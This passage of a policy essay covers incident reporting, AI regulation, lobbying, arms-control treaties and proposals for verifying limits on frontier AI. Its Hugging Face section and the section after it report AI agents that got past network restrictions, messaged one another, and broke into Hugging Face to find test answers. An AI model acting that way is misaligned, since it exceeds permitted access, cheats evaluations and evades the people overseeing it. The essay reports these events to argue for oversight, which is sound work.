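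Near-miss reporting is another reply to the objection, since it lets people learn from accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington because its crew misunderstood an instruction about altitude, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a system that lets crews report mistakes confidentially. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports, and people who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty.

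Learning from mishaps only works if people can tell which ones matter. Nuclear engineers can list what else would have had to fail for a stuck valve to melt a core, and even so their estimates differed by a factor of thirty. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI system that might escape human control. Most worryingly, a more capable system might hide its failures, so reports might stop coming as the danger grew. Near misses therefore weaken the objection but don't remove it, and they help only if somebody acts on them.

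### The laws on frontier AI

Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model, though both have some rules on reporting.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). As in aviation, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU delayed the act's separate duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated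 products until August 2028.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

He signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a new state office will enforce it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which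 is very little for companies of that size. Illinois has a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, in *United States*).

There was still no equivalent federal law in early December 2026. In September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, under which internal and external auditors are to assess safety. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary, though it leaves room for later regulation. The 737 MAX is a warning about this arrangement, since Boeing's certifiers at least had legal duties to the FAA, while no law gives the accord's auditors any such duty.

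### Lobbying for and against the rules

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying then weakened the safety and liability provisions of SB 53 as well. New York's governor cut the maximum fines in the RAISE Act from $10 million and $30 million before she signed it.

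The industry's main aim since then has been a federal law that overrides the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, claims this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

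The Trump administration has been a more effective opponent. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill on safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% and plans to bring the bill back.

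Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped to finance Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

OpenAI's public position has also changed since 2024. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) committed the company to "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements and to supporting state bills until Congress acts. The change is real, but a company can sincerely want a national law and still lobby to keep it mild.

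### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested whether AI companies and governments could learn from an accident that killed nobody. OpenAI had turned off some of its product safeguards to measure how well several models could exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but they reached it anyway, shared what they found with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, all without any person telling them to.

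OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long the warning signs had been there:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal system, and the security team repairs it without grasping the wider problem |
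| By 8 July | The tests resume, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who did it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

As at Davis-Besse in 1977, somebody had seen the problem in time, but the people who could have stopped it did not understand what it meant. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company was not running it on these tests. The industry also had warnings from METR, which in May had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

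American law may not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company might need a full investigation to determine that, but it is supposed to report before investigating fully. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody is hurt, and to give more detail about models that the public can't use.

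European law did better. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. But they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The act defines a serious incident by harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). An escape that a company stopped before it caused harm would probably not qualify, although it could be just as informative.

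The outside investigation was also much weaker than one in aviation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May. The NTSB decides what to investigate and can demand evidence, though it also relies on manufacturers for technical help. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

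### What changed afterwards

OpenAI made the fastest changes. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and its models' behaviour. It now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models can use tools during training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

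These steps did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. Shelving the release is the best evidence that the company had become more cautious, because doing so is expensive. But OpenAI decides for itself when to resume, whereas Boeing had to satisfy the FAA.

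Official inquiries have produced little so far. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, though Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. No government body seems to have published its own account of the incident.

Eleven AI bills cleared congressional committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The most relevant is the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they must have started work on it earlier. The original version would also have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori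 Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand. She also wants wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

California went further, and by November Newsom had signed two laws that began as bills in early 2025. One creates a framework for organisations that check AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. He then released recommendations to make independent testing compulsory, let the state shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) presents the recommendations as a response to dozens of recent escapes and to the prospect of AI improving itself. The recommendations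 are not yet law, and the signed laws don't seem to require developers to hire an auditor, since the recommendations include that requirement.

The incident therefore explains some of the changes much better than others:

| Change | Status in early December 2026 | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pauses and new monitoring | Done by choice | The incident, and concern about its next model's hacking ability |
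| OpenAI's September pause and shelved release | Done by choice | The later escape and internal tests |
| Disclosure to the EU's AI Office | Done | The EU law of 2024 |
| New York's and Illinois's duties | Start in 2027, with Illinois's audits in 2028 | Bills written before the incident |
| California's two laws on checking AI | Signed | Earlier bills, perhaps helped by the incident |
| California's shutdown and testing proposals | Not law | The incident and others like it |
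| White House accord | Voluntary | Company leaders' alarm, partly about the incident |
| Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act | Not law | Probably a mixture of the incident, state laws and the election |

Reform also changed OpenAI before anything went wrong. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fitted the new Californian and European rules.

None of these changes can clearly be traced to protest, and the incident itself helped campaigners recruit. Campaigners may have more influence on what Congress does next. Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that public engagement and the new state laws had made her more optimistic about a federal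 law. Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze, to halt frontier development while Congress writes that law.

Kefauver's experience suggests that if another accident pushed Congress to act in a hurry, it would be more likely to pass a bill already in front of it than to create a licensing system that nobody had drafted. The bills now in front of it mostly concern audits, incident reports and the ability to shut a system down.

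## International treaties and verification

An American law on AI would not restrain a developer in Shanghai. Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone only falls behind less careful rivals, and governments can make the same argument about countries. A treaty is meant to solve this problem by having each government hold back on the condition that the others do too.

A treaty can lower a shared risk only if it binds the states that could cause the harm, its members can detect cheating in time to respond, and each state is better off complying than cheating or staying out. Even then, it may achieve little if its members would have behaved the same way without it.

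Governments have tried to use treaties to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer (the Montreal Protocol), nuclear weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT), biological weapons and chemical weapons.

| | Montreal Protocol | NPT | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1989 | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 198 | about 190 | nearly 190 | 193 |
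| Important states outside | None | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Egypt, Israel | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Ways to detect cheating | Production and trade reports, air monitoring | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites | No inspections | Inspections of weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Cost of staying out | No trade in the chemicals with members | Little access to nuclear trade | Almost none | Limits on trade in some chemicals |

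### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

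Many American shoppers stopped buying spray cans before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Spray cans accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. The manufacturer SC Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975, and federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The change was fairly easy because other propellants and simple pumps worked well. World CFC production fell for a few years, but it was growing again by the mid-1980s because of refrigeration, foam and solvents.

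Two events revived the issue. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to regulate the remaining uses of CFCs, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade and mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1981. In 1986 it and the American industry's lobby group endorsed international limits. They had commercial reasons. If the United States acted alone, European producers would keep selling CFCs, whereas a treaty would restrict everyone and create a market for more expensive substitutes. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after an American scientific panel had found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere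 as well.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to end production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, with small exceptions.

The United States had no reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol, even if other countries did. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) reports EPA estimates from the time that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion.

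Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol and wanted cheap refrigerators. The protocol barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, so countries that stayed out lost more trading partners as membership grew. China and India still didn't join until rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the switch. Both joined over the next two years, and the fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

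Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. In 2022, the protocol's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. Governments would surely have reacted before then, so the simulation overstates how much ozone loss the treaty prevented. But CFCs last for decades, so a late reaction would still have allowed serious harm.

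Air samples revealed the protocol's best-known violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly two provinces. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back to roughly their earlier level. Detection took about six years, which was soon enough because CFC-11 does its damage over decades.

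The scientists deserve the most credit for the protocol, since nobody else could have known there was a problem. Campaigners and shoppers probably brought the 1978 ban forward, and the 1984 lawsuit pushed the US government towards the talks. Harrison guesses that protest's influence was 5 to 25 percentage points on the domestic bans and 1 to 10 on the stricter rules from 1990. That seems about right, though the lawsuit might justify a little more. Diplomats designed the trade rules and the fund, without which the treaty might have stayed limited to rich countries. The firms supplied the substitutes but deserve less credit for the restraint itself, because they supported it only once regulation looked likely.

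### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to pursue disarmament. All other members promised not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear materials. In return they would get help with civilian nuclear power.

Forecasts from the 1960s make the NPT look very successful, but they are a poor measure of what it did. Kennedy feared 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned in 1960 that some bombs would go off within ten years. Today nine states have nuclear weapons: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Both men were warning about what might happen, and Kennedy was arguing for a test ban at the time.

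Comparing members with non-members is also misleading. A government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing, so members would build fewer bombs even if the treaty had no effect. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each state was to join treaties in general, based on its record on many other agreements. After they adjusted for this willingness, members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but some of the bias probably remains, because a government's enthusiasm for treaties on trade or the environment is weak evidence of whether its generals secretly want a bomb.

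The treaty has also depended on outside pressure. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while exploring a nuclear weapon, and gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its alliance with Seoul. The United States might have applied the same pressure without the treaty, but the treaty gave it a commitment to cite and inspectors to check that South Korea kept its promise.

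Inspectors at first looked mainly at materials that governments had declared. Iraq, a treaty member, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997, the IAEA has asked members to accept wider access, and many but not all have agreed. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but enforcement failed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

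The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and now hold roughly 12,000. The NPT contributed little directly to that reduction, which came mostly from separate US-Russian agreements and the end of the Cold War. New START, the last of those agreements, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without any treaty limits.

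President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. According to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. On 19 November 2026, the three countries' leaders promised to discuss nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

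Most scholars assume that fewer nuclear powers means less danger. Kenneth Waltz disagreed, arguing that nuclear weapons make governments so cautious that their gradual spread could prevent wars. Scott Sagan replied that every new arsenal adds risks of accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Even if Waltz was right about most governments, a single failure could kill millions of people, so preventing a few more arsenals was probably worth a lot.

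### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it almost immediately. It employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme, much of it disguised as civilian biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

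The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. Members had to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watched. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes that members had declared, more than 90% of it American or Russian. Not all of this was due to the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and the two countries had agreed on deep cuts in 1990. But the convention let each side see that the other had finished, and it also covered countries that had made no such promise.

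Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have cheated. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and inspectors later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine several times. Its main punishment under the convention was to lose its voting rights in 2021. Inspectors confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stocks, but the following March a Russian-designed nerve agent poisoned a former spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

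Inspection explains only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Chemical weapons had lost much of their value to modern armies, so governments gave up less by banning them. Chemical arsenals are also easier to detect, because a useful one takes tonnes of material, while a laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria can look much like one that makes vaccines. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the biological convention, arguing that they would miss violations and expose military and commercial secrets.

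Inspectors would probably have noticed something wrong in the Soviet case, though. When American and British experts visited some of the sites in 1991, they saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, including a chamber for testing explosions. Inspections might therefore have exposed a programme as large as the Soviet one, even if they would miss a small one. An engineered pandemic could kill far more people than any stock of nerve gas, so the weaker treaty covers the weapon more likely to cause a catastrophe.

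### What 224 studies found about treaties

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects, covering subjects from human rights to the environment, and pooled the results of the 82 stronger ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make the other treaties more effective.

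This fits the treaties above reasonably well. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, but it used trade restrictions to get countries to join. The Biological Weapons Convention had no serious way to punish violators.

Hoffman and colleagues' finding about enforcement has the same selection problem as the studies of the NPT. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply, so a treaty with penalties might work well even if nobody used them. The average across so many treaties is also a weak guide to how an unusual one would perform. An AI treaty could be an exception, but its designers would need a good reason to expect that.

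### Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

Some proposals for AI borrow directly from weapons treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a worldwide limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model.

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. MIRI wants a coalition led by the United States and China to halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's safe applications. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside estimates put GPT-4,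 released in 2023, at about twenty times the upper limit, so the ban would cover even new models well below today's frontier.

Members would find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track every new one. Nobody could keep more computing power outside those sites than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is far more than a hobbyist would spend but trivial for a frontier developer. Members would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking machines to pressure countries that refused to join.

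By a rough calculation, inspectors would have to find clusters of only a thousand or so H100 chips. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, a thousand would reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Sixteen would need about five years, so small users pose little threat. At the same price, a thousand would cost about $31 million, and they would need less than two megawatts of electricity. Satellites can easily spot a site like Anthropic's 720-megawatt building in West Virginia, but a government could hide a two-megawatt cluster in an ordinary factory.

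Inspectors would therefore have to account for the chips themselves, not just look for large buildings. New chips are relatively easy to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But companies have already sold millions of chips without a register of where they went, and smugglers have taken some to China. China is also developing its own. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Controls that depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands would weaken as China caught up.

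Finding a chip does not show how it is being used, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The draft would at first rely on on-site inspectors to tell the difference. Companies and armies would worry that inspections could expose their secrets, as the United States did when it considered biological weapons inspections in 2001.

Research is even harder to check. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, the limits on computing power would have to be lowered, and a smaller hidden cluster would be enough to train it. Methods for spreading training across many small sites would cause a similar problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how an international body could check a ban on such research, but deliberately leaves open which research to ban. The MIRI draft would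 rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Pasechnik did expose the Soviet programme, but only when he defected about fifteen years after it began.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe their draft would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though new methods could undermine it. They also acknowledge that the political will does not exist. A similar text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, warns that its authors are neither policymakers nor experts in international law.

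The political will may be slow to develop if one side thinks a treaty would lock in the other's lead. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By that reasoning, a freeze on AI that left the United States ahead would look unfair to Chinese leaders, even if inspectors could verify it.

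Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons point out that AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect than a bomb programme. The first difference makes a treaty more expensive to obey, and the second makes it harder to verify. When the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, DuPont could sell another refrigerant, but an AI developer has nothing equivalent to sell in place of a more capable model.

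### When states would choose to pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that pausing AI development could be in a country's own interest, even if it could race ahead instead. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

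In the model, two states each decide once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system and both states suffer a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, but more slowly, and its system is certain to be safe.

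A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so if *W* is 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state *C*. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *σ* measures the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival races, a state does better to pause only when

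*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1

In an even contest (*q* = 0.5) where the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1), the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. A state should therefore match its rival's pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The formulas give these results for an even contest and for one with a clear leader:

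| Cost of a catastrophe (*C*) | Stable result |
|---|---|
| **Even contest** | |
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |
| **Leader with an 88% chance of winning** | |
| Below 1.4 | Both race |
| 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and its rival races |
| Above 3.6 | Both pause |

Verification would help most in the middle range of the even contest, where both governments would like a mutual pause but each will race if it suspects the other of racing. Inspections could give them enough confidence to stop. Below 1.6, inspections would not be enough, because each government would want to cheat even if it knew the other was complying. A treaty would then also need penalties or a way to share the winner's gains. If the loser received 30% of the value of winning, that threshold would fall to 0.8.

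The result depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. At that level, each leader would match the other's pause if a catastrophe were more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and human extinction would surely meet that threshold. If leaders thought that racing carried a 1% risk and gave them the same advantage in speed, the threshold would be about 38 times. The calculation also favors a pause by assuming that it removes all of the danger. If some risk remained, the thresholds would rise.

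The model also leaves out much of what makes treaties hard. Governments make many decisions over time, so they could respond to cheating. More than two countries may be able to compete, which would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that a president facing an election may not act as a single rational state would.

One view is that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very costly. The evidence cited includes the 2023 pause letter, opinion polls, Biden's executive order on AI and the government AI safety institutes founded from 2023 onwards. Some of this is weak evidence of what current leaders believe, since Trump rescinded the order. His own statements about China are more useful.

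### Trump and Xi's talks in 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, but it does not require anyone to slow AI development. The teleprinter link set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis was likewise meant to prevent misunderstandings.

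Trump ruled that out, saying that the United States led by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a state with a large lead has less reason to take the risk of racing, because it is likely to win without doing so. Trump may think the lead is smaller than he claims, or that the danger is much lower than 15%.

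Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and took contrasting positions on AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people must watch.

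A day later Trump told reporters in Washington that superintelligence might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that it came amid growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

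Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would be very hard because an inspector can count chips in a building but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. In 2024 Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so part of the understanding was not new.

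Unlike most AI rules, these talks involve the two states that matter most. So far, they have produced no limits on development that inspectors could verify and no penalties for violations. Competition over chips has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The rules may slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors cannot track. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

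## Which conditions of past success hold for frontier AI

Reagan's government could accept limits on CFCs without worrying that they would help the Soviet Union. Trump thinks limits on AI would help China, and many investors think they would cost a lot of money. But AI may be easier to restrain in some ways, since only a few companies can build the most capable systems.

### Seven conditions

In the table, 2 means a condition favoured restraint, 1 means it was mixed and 0 means it hindered restraint. A 2 for money means little money was at stake. The table includes three failures because successes alone can't show which conditions matter.

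| Case | Money | Military rivalry | Number of actors | Visible harm | Elite allies | Checking compliance | Substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| GM crops, Europe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
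| Nuclear power, France (failed) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| GM crops, United States (failed) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Soviet biological weapons (failed) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **Frontier AI** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The scores are rough, and anyone who assigns them already knows how the historical cases ended, so the pattern looks neater than it should. Every success had elite allies and no failure did, but this is partly circular, because officials have to pass a ban. Visible harm seems to matter less than one might expect, since Europe turned against GM crops and biologists restricted their own research without it.

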